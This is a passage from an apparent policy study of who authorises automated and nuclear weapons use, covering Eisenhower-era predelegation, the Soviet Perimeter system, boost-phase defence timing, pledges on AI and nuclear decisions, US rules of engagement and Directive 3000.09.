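Faster analysis also can't do much to shorten the longest delay, which is the wait for radar. If software let the warning teams report after two minutes instead of four, officers could call the president sooner, but the radars would still detect nothing before about minute ten. The president would only gain time to think about an unconfirmed alarm. Making the forces and their communications more likely to survive an attack would help more, because the president could then wait to see whether the radars confirmed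 the alarm.

A sensible rule would let AI alert duty officers to a possible launch or a disagreement between sensors, but not let it raise the official confidence level or dismiss an alarm by itself. Separate programs should analyse the satellite and radar data, and the officers should keep a direct view of both. Better software could still make that view harder to use, because officers will lose the daily practice they had in 1980 if the software handles nearly all routine cases. They may also trust its judgement more readily when it is wrong.

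## The nuclear precedent: authority to fire given in advance

In the 1950s, American planners faced the possibility that a president with only minutes to decide might be out of reach or already dead. One of their answers was *predelegation*, in which a superior authorizes the use of a weapon in advance, under stated conditions. The instructions they wrote are the closest historical equivalent of a firing rule for an automated weapon, because in both cases someone decides in writing before the attack and may be impossible to consult once it has begun.

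### Always and never

Political leaders want nuclear weapons to work whenever they order it, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without an order. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the "always-never dilemma". They add a third demand, which is much closer civilian control than governments keep over other weapons. Measures that serve one of these demands often harm another, as when a lock that stops a disloyal officer also stops a loyal one who has lost the code.

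The US Strategic Air Command could send its bombers off on a doubtful warning because the crews flew only to a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back there unless they received a coded order to go on. The air force called this "fail safe" and later "positive control". A crew whose radio failed would therefore return home, but an enemy could also stop the attack by jamming the order. A ballistic missile has no such turning point, so every safeguard has to work before launch.

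Coded locks, or *permissive action links*, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code that its keepers do not normally have. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied bases. If a lock takes a six-digit code and disables the weapon after ten wrong tries, a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. Bruce Blair claimed that Strategic Air Command kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years, so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The air force has denied ever using that code.

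The two-person rule forbids anyone to handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach. A launch also normally needs the agreement of two centres out of the five in a squadron. Suppose each centre would carry out a genuine order with probability 0.9, because the attack might have destroyed it, and would launch without an order with probability 1 in 10,000. If the centres fail independently, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

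| Who must agree | Genuine order carried out | Launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| One centre | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two centres out of two | 81% | 1 in 100 million |
| Any two out of five | 99.95% | 1 in 10 million |

Requiring any two of the five centres is better in both respects than relying on one, so the two demands do not always conflict. But a convincing false order would deceive all five centres at once. Crews therefore compare codes in each order with sealed codes in their safe, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity against a card the president carries. These checks establish who sent an order, but not whether the attack that prompted it is real.

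### Eisenhower's instructions

In February 1955 a panel of scientists advised President Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defence, because a nuclear blast could destroy a bomber without a direct hit. Bombers would arrive too soon after detection for anyone to ask permission, so the panel also wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use" of these warheads. Every use of a nuclear weapon had required the president's explicit approval until Eisenhower signed the first exception on 18 April 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

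The exception was meant to be secret, but the general in charge of air defence described it to a magazine in 1957. He said his officers would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation in May 1957, and officials then spent more than two years drafting detailed instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that the president repeatedly tightened the language. The authority went to a few very senior officers, including the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. Feaver and Geers put the number of officers at up to seven between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

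Eisenhower thought that extending advance authority to use nuclear weapons to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". In December 1958, the National Security Archive reports, he also did not want senior commanders to pass it down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. Spreading the authority more widely does increase the risk of misuse. If each holder had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse over 20 years would be 1.4% with seven holders. If each of the seven passed the authority to ten subordinates, the chance would rise to about 14%.

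McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, gave the clearest summary of the conditions in September 1964, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. He described the version then in force, which Johnson understood to be basically what Eisenhower had approved.

| Emergency | Contact with the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
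| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | Not required if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not required if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

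The rule was loosest where the weapons would explode in the upper atmosphere or at sea. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that a nuclear decision was much less serious when only military forces would be hit. Even so, under the second row, a commander could act before any missile had left the water, based on a judgement about what a submarine was about to do, which in ordinary rules of engagement is a finding of hostile intent.

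The assault in the last row did not have to be nuclear. In Burr's example, the European commander could have responded with nuclear weapons if Warsaw Pact troops had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany with conventional ones. The instructions did exclude minor clashes and incursions.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which is still partly secret, set other limits. Commanders had to make sure they did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". They could retaliate only against the enemy identified as responsible, and retaliation from an ally's territory had to comply with any agreements with its government. The authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor. The parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to alert bomber crews that they might be recalled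 before reaching their targets. An early draft, which the documentary website The President and the Bomb reproduces as *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, also limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president.

### What later presidents changed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the rules for air defence around Florida allowed only conventional warheads. General John Gerhart, the head of NORAD, objected that most of the army's Nike-Hercules batteries had none. The Joint Chiefs kept the restriction but said defenders could use nuclear weapons if a pattern of events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. A general in their war room then had to ask whether Gerhart was right about the warheads. Gerhart was mostly right, although the battalion on its way to Florida carried conventional warheads on all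 72 of its missiles. Without that battalion, a sensible restriction could have left the batteries with nothing they were allowed to fire.

In September 1964 Johnson told the public that he alone controlled nuclear weapons. Because this was inaccurate, Bundy advised him to admit that instructions existed for some special contingencies, but Johnson did not correct the statement.

Johnson made a much larger change four years later. The standing orders, then code-named Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) includes notes of the 14 October 1968 meeting at which Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing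 the orders. "This was dangerous," Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, told him. Johnson approved the changes the next day. Commanders could now make a limited response against the appropriate country, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

The old orders are hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's limit on whom commanders could attack, or with Bundy's summary, which named only the Soviet Union. Burr suggests that a separate war plan may have required the wider response, and that the 1964 instructions apparently did not tell commanders to spare China. If so, the condition for acting was carefully drafted, but the response came from another document. An automated defence could easily have the same fault if one office writes the criteria for opening fire and another loads the list of targets.

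What happened afterwards is mostly secret, and the government has not said publicly whether any predelegation survives. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the United States planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the arrangements. In 1998 the White House would not comment, but unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements remained (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). The Acronym Institute (1998) reported that Blair believed the practice had probably continued, but that he said his evidence ended with the Reagan administration.

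### Whether it was worth the risk

Feaver and Geers present the case for predelegation mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. If an attack killed the president, command would pass by law to politicians who had probably never studied a nuclear war plan, and several of them might be dead too. Passing command automatically to the next surviving officer could produce several "presidents" as radio links failed and recovered. Written instructions given in advance avoid both problems and cost almost nothing. They also give an enemy less reason to kill the president.

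The main objection is that the instructions undermine the locks. A commander who may have to act after losing all contact with political leaders needs everything required to issue a valid order, and can therefore make an unauthorised order look valid to everybody further down the chain of command. The system depends on the commander's integrity, and not all officers shared the politicians' caution. Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack.

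Advance instructions to fire can deter an enemy only if it knows they exist, but an enemy that knows the details can look for ways around them. Britain has a partial solution. Each prime minister writes a letter for the commander of a missile submarine, to be opened only if a nuclear war has cut the submarine off. The letters' existence is public, but the navy destroys unused ones, presumably unread.

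Feaver and Geers find the case for advance authority much stronger for defensive weapons, which are useful only for a short time and would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada. That seems right, though Canada had less reason to be reassured. An agreement of June 1959 let American fighters carry nuclear air-defence rockets into Canadian airspace whenever NORAD's commander declared a high enough state of readiness. According to NORAD's historical summary, the agreement ran for only one year, so both governments would soon have to review it.

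### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union had the same fear of losing its leaders and built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. It apparently entered service in 1985. The fullest description comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command. In the usual version of his account, four conditions have to hold in turn:

| Condition | If it holds | If it doesn't |
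|---|---|---|
| The leadership switches the system on during a crisis | Sensors begin looking for an attack | The system stays dormant |
| Sensors for light, shock and radiation detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | The system checks its links to the General Staff | It keeps waiting |
| The General Staff does not respond | Authority passes to duty officers in a deep bunker | The General Staff keeps the decision |
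| The duty officers decide to launch | Command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles | No order goes out |

Perimeter was therefore a form of predelegation in which machines checked most of the conditions and people took the last step. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a similar sequence but says authority passed to "local commanders", and it notes disagreement over how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In interviews in the 1990s, other former Soviet officials described a fully automatic version, which at least one said the military had rejected. There is better evidence for the command rockets, which Soviet forces flew in tests, than for the rules for firing them. In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed, but nobody has published its operating instructions.

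Yarynich argued that the system gave leaders a reason to wait. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and do nothing else, confident that a real attack would still bring retaliation. This is a serious argument because such a system removes much of the pressure to launch on warning, but only if the leader trusts it. Because the system was secret, it also did little to deter the United States.

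The second and third conditions also provide less protection than they seem to, because one accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could satisfy both by setting off the sensors and cutting the links. The duty officers would then have to work out from inside a bunker whether it was war or an accident. They might have little more information than the machine had, much like the Patriot crew that had one label and one unanswered query.

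### Missile defence and the price of thirty seconds

The closest modern case to Eisenhower's air-defence order is the plan to shoot down long-range missiles during the *boost phase*, while their engines are still burning. A missile is bright then and usually hasn't released its warheads and decoys, but the phase lasts only three to five minutes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) works out the timing for interceptors in orbit, using two North Korean missiles as examples.

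The Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for 289 seconds. The study assumes that sensors can confirm its launch after 45 seconds and that computers need another 20 to plot an interceptor's course. An interceptor that leaves at 65 seconds has to hit by 285, which gives it 220 seconds. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. Interceptors could leave at 45 seconds and would have to hit by 165, which gives them 120 seconds. Protecting Alaska or the northern states would require a hit 10 to 25 seconds earlier.

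Any time that a person spends deciding comes out of the interceptor's flight, so each interceptor covers less ground and the defence needs more of them. An interceptor that accelerates at a constant rate *a* to a final speed *v* covers, in *t* seconds, a distance of roughly

d = v × (t − v/2a)

With the study's values of 4 km/s and ten times the acceleration of gravity, v/2a is about 20 seconds. For the Hwasong-15, taking 30 seconds to decide cuts the distance from 800 km to 680 km. The number of interceptors needed to cover an area grows with 1/d², so it rises by a factor of (800/680)², or 1.38. For the Hwasong-18, the distance falls from 400 km to 280 km and the number roughly doubles. The formula is crude, and the study puts the reach against the Hwasong-15 nearer 1,000 km, but its full estimates show much the same pattern:

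| Attack | Interceptors with no time to decide | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The study estimates that the constellation of 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. At that rate, the 1,500 extra interceptors would cost $27 billion to $49 billion, or around a billion dollars or more for each second allowed for a human decision. Cheaper commercial rockets might cut this by a factor of ten, but a government under pressure to save money would still see removing the human decision as an obvious first saving.

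Thirty seconds would not be enough to involve the president anyway. In Blair's timetable for a Russian attack, the warning teams report four minutes after launch, more than a minute after the Hwasong-18's engines would have burned out. A boost-phase defence therefore needs either an officer on watch with authority to fire or software that fires under a standing rule.

Such a rule has to weigh the danger of missing a missile, which could destroy a city, against the danger of firing by mistake. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as shooting down something harmless, the formula for comparing the two errors gives a threshold for firing of only 0.1% probability. But firing by mistake could still do serious harm. Countries launch hundreds of rockets into orbit each year, some of them with crews. An interceptor might also stop a real missile without destroying its warhead, which could then fall on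 China, Russia or Canada. And because the interceptors could attack satellites, another government might take a mistaken launch for the start of a war in space.

The existing American defence against long-range missiles has more time. Its interceptors in Alaska and California aim at warheads coasting through space, a phase that lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea. Army crews operate the system, and officials have generally described the head of Northern Command, which defends North America, as the commander responsible for its use. The government has not made public the detailed rules on who may approve a shot and when that person must first ask the defence secretary or the president.

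Golden Dome would bring back the shorter deadline. President Trump's order of 27 January 2025 called for large numbers of interceptors in space "capable of boost-phase intercept". In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) argue that these would be expensive, easy to circumvent and likely to provoke destabilising responses. Public debate has concentrated on such questions of cost and performance. It remains unclear who could authorise a shot, although the answer affects the size of the constellation. Before paying for the hardware, Congress could reasonably ask how many seconds the design allows for a decision.

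### Promises about AI and nuclear use

Most official promises about AI concern the launch of nuclear weapons, and they differ in how much of the process they cover. In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. This covers warning as well as launch. That same year, Britain's defence ministry separately promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of how its strategic systems used AI.

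The November 2024 statement by President Biden and President Xi was narrower. It affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it did not mention warning systems or the choice of targets, and it included no means of checking compliance. It still matters because two rivals agreed on it, and China had not joined the Western promise.

The 2025 American law on AI and nuclear safeguards is broader, covering the authentication of orders from command authorities as well as human action in carrying out the president's decisions. But it is weak because it is only a statement of policy, which guides officials without creating a detailed prohibition or a penalty.

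A framework accompanying the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set a more specific rule. It barred national security agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration has since rescinded the memorandum, which removes the basis for a ban that applied across agencies and covered the information a president receives. The 2025 law still applies, and the rescission does not authorise a machine to launch anything. The remaining limits depend more on the Pentagon's own policies, which a defense secretary can change without a vote in Congress.

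The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would restore part of this in firmer terms. The version that the Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee did not include it. The launch ban was still not law in early December.

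In Yarynich's version of Perimeter, a human decides to launch, so a modern copy that used AI to interpret the sensors might comply with both the Senate's wording and the Biden-Xi statement. But the AI would determine whether a nuclear war had begun and whether the country's leaders were dead. The three Western governments' promise comes closer to ruling this out, because those findings plainly inform the decision to launch. None of these rules would cover a conventional interceptor in orbit, even if it fired automatically at another state's rocket during a nuclear crisis.

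### Conditions, expiry and recall

Eisenhower's instructions are most useful as a model for tying permission to a particular kind of attack. They separated defence from retaliation, gave each its own targets, and required more effort to reach the president as the possible damage grew. The intercept-only rule for ships follows the same pattern. Eisenhower's drafters could leave "major assault" undefined because an experienced general would interpret it. A programmer would have to define it with numbers, and the people who approve those numbers should also see exactly what response the numbers trigger. Otherwise, they may repeat the mistake Johnson corrected in 1968.

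The documents end the authority in two ways, and each covers a weakness of the other. The authority Eisenhower gave ended when contact with the president returned, which works only if everyone notices. Feaver and Geers doubt that control would revert smoothly in a fast crisis. The agreement with Canada ended on a set date, which is much easier to check but might fall in the middle of an attack. A machine can apply both limits. It could lose its wider permission as soon as it receives a valid signal from headquarters, and after 12 hours in any case, while keeping the narrow authority to stop missiles aimed at it.

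Recall may be more useful in missile defence than the current debate suggests. An interceptor could launch as soon as sensors detect a missile and, like a bomber under positive control, turn aside unless it receives a coded order to continue. Its flight to a Hwasong-18 would last up to 120 seconds. If the order had to arrive 20 seconds before impact, an officer would gain up to 100 seconds to decide without shortening the interceptor's reach. The defence would waste an interceptor on each false alarm, and an enemy might jam the order or provoke launches to empty the constellation. Other governments would also see the interceptor launch. Still, this would use the flight time better than making the whole decision before launch.

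Nuclear predelegation differs most from conventional defence in the reason for delegating. Most of it was insurance against losing contact with the president, and a general who received the authority could still think, doubt the evidence and decline to act. A vehicle's protection system or a ship's last-ditch gun must be authorised in advance because no one has time to think. Feaver and Geers make a similar point about cyber attacks, where they expect the useful equivalent to be authority for an automated response rather than for a commander. They also note that blocking malicious traffic may need no new delegation, since network administrators can already do it.

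One mistaken use of a nuclear weapon could have started a world war, so almost any safeguard was justified. Mistaken use of a conventional interceptor need not destroy a country, and a conventional defence that had to meet nuclear standards of approval would often fail. Militaries also fire conventional systems in exercises and real attacks, and can learn from the errors. No American commander ever used the predelegated nuclear authority, so its safety record doesn't show how commanders would have interpreted it in combat.

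In one respect, however, delegating to software is riskier than delegating to generals. Seven commanders with different temperaments would have applied the same instructions differently, and one man's misjudgement would not have spread to the others. If a hundred ships run the same program with the same settings, an unusual radar echo that meets the firing criteria on one ship will meet them on every ship that detects it.

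## Who sets the rules within a state

If a hundred ships share the same firing settings, many people will have helped choose them. In the United States, the president and the defense secretary decide in broad terms when the navy may use force. Several levels down, an engineer decides what the software does if an officer leaves an entry blank. Each of them can change when a gun fires, but they have very different degrees of formal authority to do so.

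### From the president to the engineer

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues the US standing rules with the defense secretary's approval. Theatre commanders, who run all American forces in a region, can adapt them through "supplemental measures". Some of these measures need the secretary's own approval, while others can be approved by the theatre commander or subordinate officers.

| Who | What they decide | How far they may loosen a rule |
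|---|---|---|
| President and defense secretary | The standing rules, defence of other countries' forces and citizens, and any weapon or target they reserve | As far as the law allows |
| Theatre commander | Extra rules for the region | Only where the secretary has not reserved the decision |
| Area air-defence commander | Weapons control status, and who may order a shot | Within the theatre rules |
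| Ship's captain or battery commander | Automatic or manual mode, sectors and thresholds | Within the orders above, except in self-defence |
| Engineers and their managers | The available settings, their defaults and the built-in limits | Not at all on paper, but considerably in practice |

Any commander may generally tighten a rule for the units below, but may loosen it only as far as superiors permit. Suppose that P₁ to Pₙ are the sets of shots that the *n* levels of command allow, S is the set that unit self-defence allows, and M is the set the software can carry out automatically. The system may then fire automatically only at what lies in

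M ∩ ((P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ) ∪ S)

For a mission such as protecting a convoy, a shot must fall within the limits set at every level of command. If the theatre commander allows 12 automatic interceptors and the captain sets a limit of eight, the limit is eight. If the captain sets 16, the limit is still 12. Shots in self-defence are exempt from these limits, because under US rules no superior can remove the right to self-defence.

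The formula assumes that the software applies each order as its author meant, which also depends on the engineers. In the published example of a ship's doctrine statement, the height entry is open, so the rule matches objects at any height. An officer who skips the entry may not realise that this includes airliners. Programmers of the Patriot system made the criteria for an anti-radiation missile so broad that a descending Tornado jet met them, although no commander had ordered criteria that broad.

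Engineers have no command authority, but one of their software updates can loosen a rule for a whole fleet, while a captain's mistake affects a single ship. It would be sensible to treat a new software default as a change to the rules of engagement. The theatre commander would approve it, and each captain would receive a list of the changes.

### Self-defence and automatic fire

Under the US rules, a unit commander may restrict how individual members of the unit defend themselves, because their self-defence is treated as part of the unit's. Software is a tool for exercising a ship's right of self-defence, not a member of the unit with a right of its own. The captain may therefore switch it off, and is responsible for switching it on.

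It is less clear whether an admiral may order automatic fire turned off. Such a ban formally leaves the captain's right of self-defence intact. A ship's crew with 14 seconds to react loses only some protection, because it can still fire by hand. But 0.17 seconds is too short for a vehicle's crew to do so, and there the ban comes close to forbidding self-defence. American commanders have imposed such limits anyway. In 2003 the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its controllers' approval.

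Higher authorities therefore have the least formal control over the fastest weapons. If the defense secretary set a minimum level of certainty for opening fire, a captain could argue that protecting the ship justified a lower one. To avoid this dispute, the secretary could apply the minimum only to automatic fire and leave manual fire to the captain's judgment. This would work for long-range interceptors but not for a vehicle's protection system, which has no useful manual mode. With such a system, the secretary's real choice is whether to send the vehicle to places where the system might kill bystanders.

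A programmer could easily exceed the right of unit self-defence, which covers other American forces nearby but not foreign forces or citizens. Only the president or the defense secretary may authorize the defence of those foreigners. Suppose a foreign tanker is sailing 3 nautical miles, or about 6,100 yards, from an American warship whose rule covers only missiles that will pass within 1,000 yards of the ship. An officer could protect the tanker by changing that entry to 7,000 yards, which takes seconds. But the officer would then have made a decision reserved for the president or the secretary, and the form has no entry for who authorized it. The software could reject the larger number unless the officer enters a valid authorization code.

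### NATO, Germany and Britain

NATO forces on a joint operation come from countries with different laws. The North Atlantic Council approves rules for the operation from a common catalogue, and every member has to agree. The alliance's commanders then pass the rules down. Each government can hold its own troops to tighter limits, known as caveats. In the formula above, every country adds another P for its own forces.

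NATO also uses "hostile act" and "hostile intent" differently from the United States. It leaves self-defence largely to national law and applies these terms mainly to conduct that may justify force beyond self-defence. A commander who wants to act on hostile intent in that sense needs permission from the North Atlantic Council. If an aircraft turned towards two allied ships, the one under American rules might be free to fire while the one under NATO rules had to wait. The two ships would therefore need different settings even if they ran the same software.

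Courts can tighten a rule too. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The ruling concerned crime in peacetime, not war. In that setting, a German commander can't weigh the passengers' deaths, as a harm F, against a harm M, however large M is.

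In Britain, ministers approve the rules of engagement, which list what forces may do. Ordinary criminal law governs self-defence. Card Alpha, the British army's published guidance on opening fire, lets soldiers shoot only at someone who is endangering life or about to, and only if there is no other way to prevent the danger. A court considers what the soldier honestly believed. An automatic gun has no beliefs, so after a wrongful death the court would probably have to examine what its operator knew about the traffic in the area when they switched it on.

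### Directive 3000.09: approving the weapon

Rules of engagement limit how forces use a weapon they already have. In the United States, a separate Department of Defense directive, last reissued in 2023, covers which autonomous weapons the military may build and field. It requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force.

As Liang notes, the department has never clearly defined "appropriate". There is a reasonable case for keeping the term flexible, because the commander of a vehicle with automatic protection can exercise judgement only about when and where to switch it on, whereas someone sending a drone to look for tanks can exercise judgement about much more. But without a definition, it is very hard to show that a weapon fails the test.

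The directive's testing rules are more concrete. Testers must try the system under realistic conditions, against an adaptive opponent, and look for unexpected behaviour. After software changes, they must check that its critical safety features still work. Engineers must show that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It aims to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while the system still carries out its mission, and somebody has to choose that level for each weapon.

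Senior officials must also review some weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon operates only within its intended time and area, that its design accounts for risks to anything other than the target, and that operators can understand its controls.

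When there is an urgent military need, any of these four officials may ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the review. A waiver doesn't remove the separate requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review. However, the directive sets no time limit on waivers, so a weapon fielded under a waiver could stay in service long after the emergency.

Most of the fastest systems never reach the senior review, even without a waiver:

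| System | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle protection such as Trophy | No | Supervised defence of a crewed vehicle against fast attacks |
| Ship gun such as Phalanx | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against fast attacks |
| Automatic jammer | No | Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| Automatic network defence | No | The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities |
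| New drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes | No exemption applies |

There are good reasons for exempting some weapons from senior review. Navies have used automatic guns since about 1980 and know many of their faults, and the guns still go through the ordinary buying process. Officials also have to document that an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. But the exemption for supervised defence seems to cover a Patriot battery protecting a base in automatic mode, even when it fires at aircraft, because the department has long counted aircraft as *materiel*, crewed or not. The senior review is therefore unlikely to catch the kind of fault that contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

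The word "supervised" also overstates human control over the fastest of these weapons, because nobody can stop the first shot of a vehicle's protection system in 0.17 seconds. These weapons meet the directive's test, that an operator can end an engagement in time, only if "engagement" means the whole attack, so that stopping the second shot is enough.

Theatre commanders need senior approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. For example, a captain who reset a ship's defensive gun to hunt for boats along a coast would be using it for something other than local defence. Even if the rules of engagement allowed attacks on those boats, the directive would forbid using the gun's automatic mode for them without that approval.

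### Legal review of new weapons

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires states that have joined it to decide whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. American lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody could aim it at a lawful target or limit its effects as the law requires.

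The 2023 directive requires a legal review when a military service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review. A weapon that needs senior review must have a preliminary legal review before development and a completed legal review before fielding.

Lawyers reviewing a rifle can largely leave its use to the soldier, but whether an automatic gun can tell a missile from an airliner depends partly on its settings. A review of the gun with its minimum target speed set to 500 knots reveals little about how it behaves when the minimum is 200. The review should therefore cover the whole range of settings that officers can choose, or state which ones it covers. Engineers who retrain the gun's classifier every month might also be modifying the weapon each time. It doesn't seem sensible to repeat the full review every month or to skip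 further review entirely. Lawyers could instead approve limits on accuracy and permitted targets, and review the weapon again only when testing shows that a new version has crossed them.

Even a thorough legal review covers the weapon's expected use, not each attack. A gun that is lawful on the open ocean may be unlawful beside a busy airport, so the theatre commander and the captain still have to restrict where and when it fires.

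### The presidential order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. No new version had been made public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide. The president also ordered a classified annex, so some rules may have changed in secret.

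The memorandum doesn't specify how much human judgment the new directive should require. It calls for AI systems that are reliable and controllable, and defines control as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official could use that phrase to justify a shorter senior review, or could keep the review and drop some paperwork. Just Security argued in July that the existing definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. An annual review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly, but frequent revisions could leave designers unsure which standard a weapon will have to meet when it is ready.

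### Pressure to approve counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has changed the incentives for approving one kind of automated defence, counter-drone weapons. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report each case to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not hold up protection against drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

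Hegseth was responding to a growing number of unauthorized drone flights over American bases and to approvals that have historically been slow. A record of refusals could show where the process is failing without obliging anyone to approve a request.

The record makes one kind of mistake much more visible than the other. Suppose an official turns down 20 requests in a year, and one of those weapons would have hit a civilian aircraft. The record will show 20 risks of inaction but not the accident that was prevented. An official who worries about that record will tend to approve more requests. In terms of the firing threshold, the Pentagon is counting M, the damage from letting a threat through, but not F, the damage from hitting something harmless. A fairer record would also include every mistaken shot and near miss.

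The same memo directs components to send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected copy omits an earlier version's mention of a fielding review coordinated with help from a deputy general counsel. Directive 3000.09 still requires a legal review. But many counter-drone weapons that protect bases are exempt from the senior review, so the ordinary approvals matter more for them than for most autonomous weapons.

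### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a planning memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and a deadline of 7 January for giving the president a candidate for commander.

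Congress must pass a law to create a new unified command. If it doesn't, the planners wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let much of the work begin, but the secretary can delegate only powers the office already has.

The drone command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, and it does not include a mandate to write rules of engagement for each theatre. According to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), the Senate's version of the command would have some testing powers and limited powers to buy equipment. Liang adds that it would be responsible for doctrine and joint training.

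Those powers could still give it a lot of influence over automatic fire, because whoever buys a drone fleet and trains its crews also largely chooses its default settings. A single headquarters could correct a dangerous setting everywhere at once, which the scattered organisations behind the Patriot errors failed to do, but it could also spread a bad one just as widely. If the same command has to field weapons quickly and judge their tests, it will have a reason to accept a doubtful result, so the Pentagon's independent testing office should keep the final say on whether a weapon has passed.

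### What Congress has required and proposed

The defence act for 2026 mostly gave Congress more information. Section 1061 increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the act also required a common method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and a committee of senior officials to plan for more advanced AI. These provisions do not set rules for when a captain may fire a gun, but Congress has to know about such rules before it can object to them.

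The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft for 2027, completed in June. Pentagon policy can change with a secretary's signature, and the draft would put its main requirements into law. It would oblige the military to build and use autonomous weapons so that people hold "ultimate human responsibility" for force, a phrase that also appears in the title of a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Liang reports these main requirements:

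- Operators can supervise the system, and can intervene or stop it.
- Fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control.
- Controllers receive enough data to monitor the system.
- The system keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
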